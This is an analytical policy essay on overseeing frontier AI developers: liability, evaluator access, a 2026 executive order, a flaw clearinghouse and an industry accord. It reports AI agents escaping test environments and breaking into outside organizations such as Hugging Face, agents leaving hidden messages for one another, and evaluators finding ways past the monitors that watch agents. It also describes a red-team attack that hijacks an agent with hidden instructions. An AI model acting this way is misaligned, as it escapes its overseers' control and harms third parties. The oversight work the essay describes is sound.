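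The Biden White House's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 went further, proposing a law to stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability in their contracts. The law would also have set a higher standard of care for software in high-risk uses and protected companies that followed secure development practices. The proposal applied the same principle as Anderson's cash machine example, that losses should fall on whoever can prevent them. Congress never passed such a law.

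Both ideas suit an AI developer that supplies a model to hospitals. They fit the breaches of 2026 badly, because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and rules for products don't apply to something nobody has sold. An agent can also find a flaw and carry out the attack itself, whereas a flaw in ordinary software does no harm until an attacker finds it. Older areas of law may offer a closer precedent. Courts have long made companies pay when their blasting damages a neighbor's house, even if the companies were careful.

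A harmed third party has an advantage over a customer because it has not signed a contract disclaiming the developer's liability, but it still has to find out whom to sue. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events during the intrusion and still could not identify the attacker.

Making developers pay for every accident could also lead them to test less, since these breaches happened in tests meant to show how dangerous the models were. It could discourage them from looking for past breaches too. Anthropic found its three cases by searching its own records, and a more cautious legal department might have advised against the search. A rule that required secure test environments and prompt notice to victims would discourage testing and searching less than one that punished every breach a company disclosed.

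### Developers as defenders

AI developers reply that their models also make everybody else safer. In July 2025, Google said its Big Sleep agent had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, that only attackers knew about, in time to stop them from exploiting it. Anthropic says its Claude Mythos Preview model has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, whereas a year earlier AI models were finding a few dozen at most. Anthropic gives the model to selected partners such as JPMorgan Chase through Project Glasswing, according to The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026). OpenAI has a similar program called Daybreak.

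The total for Mythos is Anthropic's own count, and contractors were still checking the reports when the company announced it. More importantly, finding a flaw protects nobody until the vendor writes a patch and operators install it, which often takes operators months. Google has reported that attackers use AI to study new patches, work out what they fix and break into systems that don't have them yet. Finding many flaws at once may therefore help a bank that patches overnight but temporarily endanger a power plant that can't patch that quickly.

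Hugging Face's experience is better evidence, because it comes from a victim. An AI system helped it detect the intrusion, and AI agents reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days. But the commercial models it tried first refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its program for trusted defenders, but a victim needs that access before an attack.

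Even if developers prevent more harm than they cause, the benefits and losses fall on different people. When a bank uses Mythos to fix a flaw, that doesn't help the company whose database a Claude model entered. If a developer's work protects people who don't pay for it, the government has a reason to fund more of that work, perhaps by buying access and technical help for small water utilities. That protection doesn't justify letting the developer run its own tests less carefully.

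## Judging systems that industry understands better than government

Anthropic decided for itself that its models' three break-ins were mainly an operational failure, and few officials could have checked its reasoning. Such gaps in expertise underlie a common and only partly correct argument against using the cyber defense model for frontier AI. Critics say that in cyber defense the government had secret intelligence, skill at breaking into networks and a view across sectors that companies lacked, while in frontier AI the developers hold the models, the computing power, most of the specialists and the test results. They exaggerate what the government knew about cyber defense. They are right about the developers' advantage in money and information but less so about skill, because small outside teams have repeatedly found flaws that developers missed.

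### What the government knew about hackers

The government knew some things that no company could lawfully have learned. In 2022, FBI agents got into the Hive ransomware gang's network, took its decryption keys, and gave them to more than 300 victims, who could then unlock their files without paying. The National Security Agency looks for unknown software flaws to use in spying, and in January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious one in Windows. But it had reportedly kept another Windows flaw secret for more than five years. Someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting that flaw, and the NotPetya attackers later used it. The government's hacking skill helped companies only when officials chose to share what they had found.

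Private companies often saw attacks first. FireEye uncovered the SolarWinds campaign after an alert that someone had registered a second phone for remote logins to an employee's account. The employee had not registered it. About 18,000 customers had installed a corrupted update to SolarWinds' Orion software. The intruders, whom the United States later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, used the update to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The government's own detection system for federal networks missed the intrusions because it mainly looked for known threats.

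The government sometimes spotted what a company had missed. The State Department, for example, found spies in Microsoft's email service, though it needed Microsoft's logs to do so. Companies could see their own networks and products, while the government could see more of the attackers. The partnership was useful because neither could easily work out a whole attack alone.

### Budgets, pay and computing power

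The main American body that tests frontier models is part of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither it nor its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, can regulate developers.

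Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a two-year federal loan, for a total of about $15 million, and reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the funding ratio at about eight to one, apparently because it leaves out the loan. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

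Private funding is much larger. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

| Organization | Money | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About $15 million | One year, including half of the loan |
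| UK AI Security Institute | $80–90 million | One year, implied by the two ratios |
| METR | About $71 million | Commitments, which may cover several years |
| Anthropic | At least $200 million a year | The company's own expected safety spending, averaged |

The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee in July 2026 that the government struggles to recruit testers because they could easily earn more in industry (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Ordinary federal salaries top out just below $200,000, and developers often pay experienced researchers several times that, partly in shares.

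Computing is expensive too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's researchers each spend around $600 a day on AI tokens, the units used to meter a model's use, which comes to $150,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million appropriation would cover about 67 people, with nothing left for their salaries. The British institute can use Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer with about 5,400 specialized chips, but the largest developers train models on clusters of more than 100,000. The institutes don't need to match the developers, because testing a model takes much less computing than training one, but they do need enough to run long tests with many agents.

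### What the testers found

In May 2026 CAISI signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements let officials test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but no law requires developers or other agencies to act on its findings.

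Some of those findings were new to the developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two flaws that could let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless, but they then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

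OpenAI gave the British institute unreleased versions of its models, some with protections removed, to test whether people could misuse them for biological weapons. The institute filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports and has since been more visible than CAISI. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by CAISI.

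That comparison may be unfair to CAISI, since its findings may be secret. In June 2026, administration officials told it to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order that provides for classified tests (Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). CAISI had not resumed publishing by November.

Private evaluators have had similar success with fewer people. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI. A few good specialists can evidently find flaws within weeks if a developer gives them access. It is harder to know whether they find the most important ones, because any large system has many flaws and outsiders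 rarely hear about the tests that missed them.

Developers don't always understand their own systems well either, as OpenAI's late alert about the Hugging Face attack showed. AI researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. Checking only that an agent booked the right flight, for example, can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

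### Weapons and foreign spies

Officials know more than developers about some of the worst things a model could help people do. CAISI leads a task force that includes the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026 the task force had grown to more than ten agencies.

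Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a subject that government understands better than developers do. American law keeps information about their design secret, so a developer cannot legally compile the correct answers to check whether its model's advice would work. The Energy Department's laboratories have that information. In 2025 the department's nuclear security agency worked with Anthropic on a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones and was 96 percent accurate in early tests. The agency could describe warning signs without revealing weapons secrets. Intelligence agencies may also know which foreign groups are trying to steal a developer's model weights.

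This resembles the way government helped companies in cyber defense, but it applies to misuse and theft. The government has no comparable knowledge of why an agent ignores its instructions, and the best evidence on that is in the developers' training and test records. The government has also left out some of its own expertise. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA, which has the broadest view of infrastructure, is missing from the Super Intelligence Force that President Trump announced in October to coordinate federal work with AI companies and operators.

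### Depending on the developer for facts

An overseer that gets its facts from a developer can miss whatever the developer leaves out. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risks of its own AI systems automating research. Anthropic supplied the nonpublic evidence, which consisted of five passages removed from the published version, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026)). METR could use this material to check Anthropic's reasoning, but could not easily find problems that Anthropic had overlooked or left out.

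The Hugging Face investigation had a similar weakness. Three people spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they had planned to spend two days there and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they pointed out gaps. Investigators who had not noticed the gaps would have written their report from the less complete set.

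METR and Redwood stood by their findings, but acknowledged that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. Any evaluator that hopes to be invited back has the same reason to be gentle, and readers cannot tell from a published report how much this affected it.

The public may also hear about only a few incidents. ITPro reports that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control." If this allegation is even roughly right, outsiders knew about very few of the incidents.

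One organization also does much of the outside work. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine risks from the agents they use internally. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. If METR misunderstands a risk, it may repeat the mistake at all four companies. METR is also a tempting target for hackers. In 2026, hackers stole one of its access keys for public models, although METR believes they got no sensitive information.

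### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to what employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control," but two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

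Their eventual agreements differ considerably. The Anthropic terms below come from Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and most of the OpenAI terms come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi.

| | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR employees | Apollo Research: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks at first |
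| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk teams, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the task |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Set topics; METR's first assessment covers one large training run |
| Publication | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly dispute | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

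OpenAI's terms give the evaluators less access than employees have. The evaluators cannot read its internal chat system, and none of them is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses. A fourth group, Goodfire, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it more like a consultant.

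Anthropic's agreement with METR is much better, but Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work of Faculty, Accenture's AI business, even though the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no such commercial ties.

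Evaluators' access also depends on employees' willingness to talk. OpenAI fired three people in October for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, the firings give their former colleagues a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

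### What bank examiners have that evaluators lack

Anthropic compares its program to bank supervision. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators put examiners inside it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and six people cannot audit a frontier developer.

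Anthropic could fix that by admitting more people, but the legal difference is harder to fix. A bank cannot choose its examiners, withhold records from them or tell them to leave. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, charges them fees, so it doesn't depend on Congress for its yearly budget, and it can pay more than most federal agencies.

Access and expertise don't guarantee good supervision. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The examiners had found many of its problems but had been slow to make it fix them. Bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, so METR can tell the public more about Anthropic than an examiner can about a bank. However, METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

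### Choosing among the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | Independence | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Staff time and the risk of leaks | Limited while developers choose them and set the terms | Too new to judge, though shorter visits found new flaws |
| Periodic audits | Less staff time, but a narrower view | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, using evidence the company supplied |
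| Secondments from industry | A salary for a year or two | Weak if the person expects to return to the developer | Little public evidence |
| Better government pay | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Strong if politicians leave the office alone | The British institute's findings are encouraging |
| Compelled access | Expert staff and legal disputes | Strong, because developers cannot refuse | Long used in banking |

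Kratsios wants specialists to join the government for "tours of duty". A researcher from an AI developer would know where to look for problems, but might hesitate to embarrass a future employer. Politics can also end an appointment early. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because it was hostile to his former employer, Anthropic, according to Transformer.

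Hiring permanent staff would avoid the problem of divided loyalty and would be cheap by the industry's standards. A House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million. If each specialist cost $400,000 including benefits and overhead, $100 million would pay for 150 of them and leave $40 million for computing. With $20 million, CAISI could hire 50 and have nothing left for computing. But the authority to pay more doesn't bring in staff quickly. Congress let the Department of Homeland Security create a special pay system for cybersecurity experts in 2014, and the department didn't launch it until 2021.

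A government tester also needs protection from the rest of the government. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center has no permanent director. METR can at least dispute Anthropic's redactions publicly, while CAISSI, which works for the public, currently publishes nothing about any developer's models.

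A legal power to demand developers' records would do the most to correct the imbalance, because having those records is the developers' main advantage. With that power, the Hugging Face investigators could have demanded all the transcripts on the first day without worrying about being invited back. Congress could grant it along with statutory audits. But an agency with 20 specialists could not make much use of records from five developers, so the power would achieve little without the larger budget.

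## Running voluntary oversight of frontier AI

No federal agency can inspect a frontier AI developer the way examiners inspect a bank, so officials mostly see what developers choose to show them. In 2026 the Trump administration set up voluntary oversight, asking developers to submit new models for testing, report the software flaws they find, bring in outside auditors and isolate their test environments. Developers may decline any of these requests, but the government can put pressure on them in other ways, as it did with Anthropic in June.

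### One model under the June order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of AI models with advanced hacking abilities. An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026), but the final order allows 30. Trump had canceled an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

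Suppose a developer finishes training an imaginary model called Heron in 2027 and takes part in every step.

| Date | What happens | What the order provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | The developer starts testing how well Heron can hack | Nothing until the developer contacts the government |
| 10 August | The developer asks whether Heron is a "covered frontier model" | Classified tests and a decision by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) |
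| 1 September | Officials start working with Heron | Up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners get the model |
| 1 October | A bank, a cloud company and a power company use Heron to look for flaws in their own systems | Officials help choose these partners |
| 1 November | The developer releases Heron to the public | No approval needed |

A covered frontier model is one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set through the classified tests. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials, including the director of CISA. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping people make biological weapons would not qualify.

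Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so Heron's developer might learn that its model passed the threshold but not what the threshold was. Austin and Barsky (2026), in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, point out that this makes it hard for developers to know which models will interest the government. But publishing the tests could give attackers ideas and let developers train their models to pass or fail them.

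The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. In this example, officials get Heron 60 days before the public does. Early access gives partners time to fix flaws before criminals can use Heron to find them. The order also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. If CISA can do this, small operators will get some of the help that large banks already receive from developers.

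### What happens if the developer refuses

Heron's developer could skip the process and release the model in July without breaching any duty under the order. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, expect that a company that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity help or become a trusted partner for other models. These disadvantages would matter much more to a company that sells to the Pentagon than to one that sells mainly to consumers.

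The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The government can still use its powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department did so ten days later, on 12 June, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic took both offline worldwide. The government said a partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards. CNN identified the partner as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was.

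Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that exporting the models no longer required a license. He also said Anthropic had agreed to address the models' security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. That same month, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

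The review did not exist yet, so neither company had refused it. But developers now know, when they consider refusing, that the government can take a model off the market within days of launch. They don't know what would trigger this, because Commerce and Anthropic never explained what technical changes had ended the controls.

### Harm before release

If Heron's agents escape from a test on 15 July and break into a hospital, officials will not get access to the model for another 48 days. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so officials who get access 30 days before a release would never have got access to it.

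A cautious developer might involve officials earlier, since developers can contact the government while a model is still in development. Even then, the classified tests measure how well the model can hack, not how well the developer can contain it, and a model that scores high needs better containment.

The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers. This approach is better suited to criminals than to careless developers, because the main federal hacking law generally requires intentional access, and a developer could argue that it never intended its agents to attack anyone.

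### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for flaws

The June order gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* describes it as a coordination group for AI developers and providers of essential services. The Treasury runs it with the Pentagon and CISA.

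Suppose Heron finds a flaw in a free program that many pump controllers use, and two other companies' models find it the same week. The volunteers who maintain the program could get three reports of the same flaw, mixed in with false alarms. Gold Eagle is supposed to merge the duplicates, confirm the flaw is real and decide how urgent it is. Engineers from industry and government then help fix it, and the clearinghouse passes the fix to operators. Speed matters because patches were arriving an average of seven days after attackers' exploits, according to the security firm Mandiant, cited in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

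Reports come in through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center. CISA's Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program already used VINCE, so Gold Eagle partly expands an older service. Katie Moussouris, who leads Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that filtering reports and sending fixes to everyone affected would be valuable. But she said the center had too few analysts for a program of this size, and that a single database full of unpatched flaws would tempt hackers. She also doubted that the Treasury had the necessary relationships with researchers and software makers.

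Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor saw no need for Gold Eagle. He said private companies were already doing this work well, and that the government should rebuild CISA, which Congress had assigned the government's share of the job. CISA has since started moving its own cases to a new platform, VINCE-NT. Reports to CISA must go through VINCE-NT after 17 November, according to a notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. The change might relieve Carnegie Mellon's analysts but add work for CISA's reduced staff.

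Companies that give information to Gold Eagle rely on the 2015 information-sharing law for legal protection. In July a senior White House official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law expired, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The law now runs until 11 December.

*White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House declined to name the participating companies. No public figures show how many flaws Gold Eagle has helped to fix, or how quickly. Moussouris advised officials in August to measure a baseline so they could later tell whether the clearinghouse had helped. CISA's automated feed for threat indicators has no such measure.

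### The AI-ISAC that has not opened

In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for Homeland Security, CAISI and the National Cyber Director to set up an AI-ISAC, a center for sharing information about threats to AI security. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would finish, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that he said officials wanted to "get that relationship right". The center does not appear to have opened since.

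Gold Eagle is only a partial substitute for an AI-ISAC because it deals with software flaws. An AI-ISAC could also let developers warn each other about attempts to steal model weights, or about tricks that agents had used to escape a test environment. Developers don't need to wait for the government to create one, since banks and phone carriers set up their own. If developers paid for it themselves, a new administration could not close it by cutting its funding.

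### Six companies sign an accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its main clauses. Each company promised to have:

- controls that monitor its models during training and deployment and keep them from hacking other systems "in unintended ways"
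- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of its board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord covers training, so it applies to Heron in July, when the June order does not. It is also the only one of these arrangements in which companies have committed to outside checks of their controls. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. Each company can choose its own, as vendors did under the Common Criteria. The accord requires the auditors' reports to go to the company's board, but not to the government or the public.

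*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord created no new legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms less favorably as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company might face a case for deceiving consumers if it falsely claimed to have an outside auditor, but it would probably face only embarrassment if it openly dropped its auditor.

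The signers did agree that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. That will make it harder for them to argue later that the four steps are unreasonable.

### Guidance on test environments

By autumn, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed that models had escaped from tests and hacked outside organizations. On 16 October, CISA, the NSA and CAISI (by then called CAISSI) published voluntary guidance on preventing this. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing such tests.

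The agencies recommend protections at several layers: the model, the software that runs it, the computer and the network. If one layer fails, another may still block the agent or raise an alarm. Developers should also search their test environments for hidden messages between agents and for ways an agent might keep its access.

The guidance warns developers against using only AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors because their tests produce too much data for people to read. Human reviewers can still check samples and investigate alarms, and fixed technical limits, such as a blocked network connection, work without monitoring.

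Finally, the agencies want companies to use independent auditors and write policies on when to shut down a test. They also want executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a test, after staff brief them on the risks. Such briefings might have helped OpenAI's leaders act on the warnings before the Hugging Face breach. Nobody verifies that developers follow the advice, though an auditor hired under the accord could use it as a checklist.

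### The task force and CISA's absence

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and that David Sacks, a former AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

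The task force has 120 days to report to Trump, so its findings are due in early 2027. Under its charter, it is to consider whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. It may therefore recommend regulation to an administration that resists it.

CISA was still missing from public discussions of the task force a month after the announcement. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports experts' concern that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. In May, months before the task force existed, Michael Daniel, a White House cyber coordinator under President Obama, told Axios that CISA lacked "the bench strength" for policy discussions about AI, which may explain its absence.

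The omission is odd because CISA knows the task force's subjects well. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage infrastructure operators to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble. Michael also described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. CISA has spent more than four years working on a reporting rule for operators and has heard most of their objections. It may still contribute through Homeland Security, which the task force is supposed to coordinate with.

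The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had its own AI Safety and Security Board in 2024. According to DHS's *Over 20 Technology and Critical Infrastructure Executives, Civil Rights Leaders, Academics*, its 22 members included OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the heads of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum, and civil rights leaders. The board brought AI developers and infrastructure operators together, but it lasted less than a year.

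### The four questions

| Arrangement | Whom it covers | Who checks | What follows a refusal | Does it outlast a change of politics? | Closest precedent and how it fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order's review | Developers that submit models | The NSA and other agencies, in secret | No penalty under the order | A president can revoke it | TSA's voluntary pipeline reviews: Colonial postponed its review and was then attacked |
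| Gold Eagle | Those who choose to report or receive flaws | Its engineers check flaws, but no public measure checks its results | Nothing | Depends on the order and an expiring law | CISA's automated feed: one company supplied most of the data, effect on attacks unknown |
| AI-ISAC | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Nothing | It could, if members paid for it | Banks' FS-ISAC: running since 1999 |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Internal teams, outside auditors and board committees | Embarrassment | Each company can abandon it | Phone carriers' promises: outsiders cannot verify them |
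| October guidance | Developers that test agents | Nobody | Nothing | Agencies can withdraw it | NIST's framework: widely used, benefit unmeasured |
| Task force | Mainly federal agencies | The White House | It has no known power over companies | A president can dissolve it | Homeland Security's AI board: closed within a year |

Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, and a future president could easily revoke his. The practice of testing models before release has outlasted Biden's order. Levi and colleagues see the June order as continuing the promises that Biden's White House obtained from developers in 2023.

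### Who has taken part so far

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House finished its review framework by 1 August but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. In early September, Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". No developer has publicly refused, but this is weak evidence of wide participation because neither the government nor the companies have to disclose who took part or publish results.

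The review may also leave out models that criminals use. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the review would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones. The June order offers no way to review a downloadable foreign model unless its developer volunteers.

Anthropic and OpenAI have brought in outside evaluators, as the accord requires, but both had promised to before signing it. It is hard to tell what the accord has changed at any of the six companies, since it sets no deadlines and requires no public reports.

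### The case for staying voluntary

Speed is the best argument for these arrangements. The administration designed its review in 60 days and opened Gold Eagle in six weeks. The electricity industry's latest rules on virtual computers will take nearly four years, and several generations of AI models could appear in that time. A rule written in 2024 would probably have included little about agents that leave each other messages. The October guidance covers that problem, and the agencies can revise it without waiting for Congress.

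Without the threat of fines, developers may also be more willing to search for escaped agents and report them. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argues for close collaboration with industry and against overregulation, partly because of competition with China (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

The small number of companies also makes voluntary oversight easier. Officials can invite six chief executives to one meeting, which they could not do with the country's 50,000 community water systems. The executives can also see whether their rivals have made the same promise. But the small number would make inspection easier too. France expects to supervise at least 15,000 organizations under NIS2, while an American inspector of frontier developers might have fewer than ten.

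Semafor argues that it is too early for the government to certify models as safe and compares them to the airplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of new rules and better technology to become safe. The comparison also supports early regulation. Congress required federal licenses for pilots and inspections of aircraft in 1926, when flying was still dangerous, and regulators improved the rules as they learned from crashes.

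### The critics' case

Critics object first to the framework's secrecy. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to publish it. The public can't tell whether a review is thorough without knowing the rules of the process, such as how long reviews take and what officials do when they find a serious danger. The government could publish those rules and still keep the hacking tests classified.

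Critics also doubt that the arrangements will last or have much force. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, says the task force has no durable strategy backed by Congress. Senator Mark Warner complained in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* that nobody knew whether Clayton's new role would include setting safety standards or reviewing advanced models.

Developers' record of policing themselves before the accord partly supports the critics. According to CNA, developers often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. A company that expects bad publicity has a reason to wait, especially if the victim hasn't noticed. Under the accord, companies are asked to identify and fix problems promptly, but its four commitments don't include telling victims.

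Competition could also weaken the promises. If one developer waits a month for a government review and its rival doesn't, the rival may win customers, so both may skip the review unless it is mandatory.

Some of the unhappiness comes from the industry. Gold reports that AI companies have widely called for more consistent regulation since the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer in Heron's position could follow every voluntary step and still face export controls a few days after launch, even though the administration presents its approach as light. Under a published rule, the developer would give up some freedom but know in advance what the government expects.

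## Imposing binding duties on frontier AI developers

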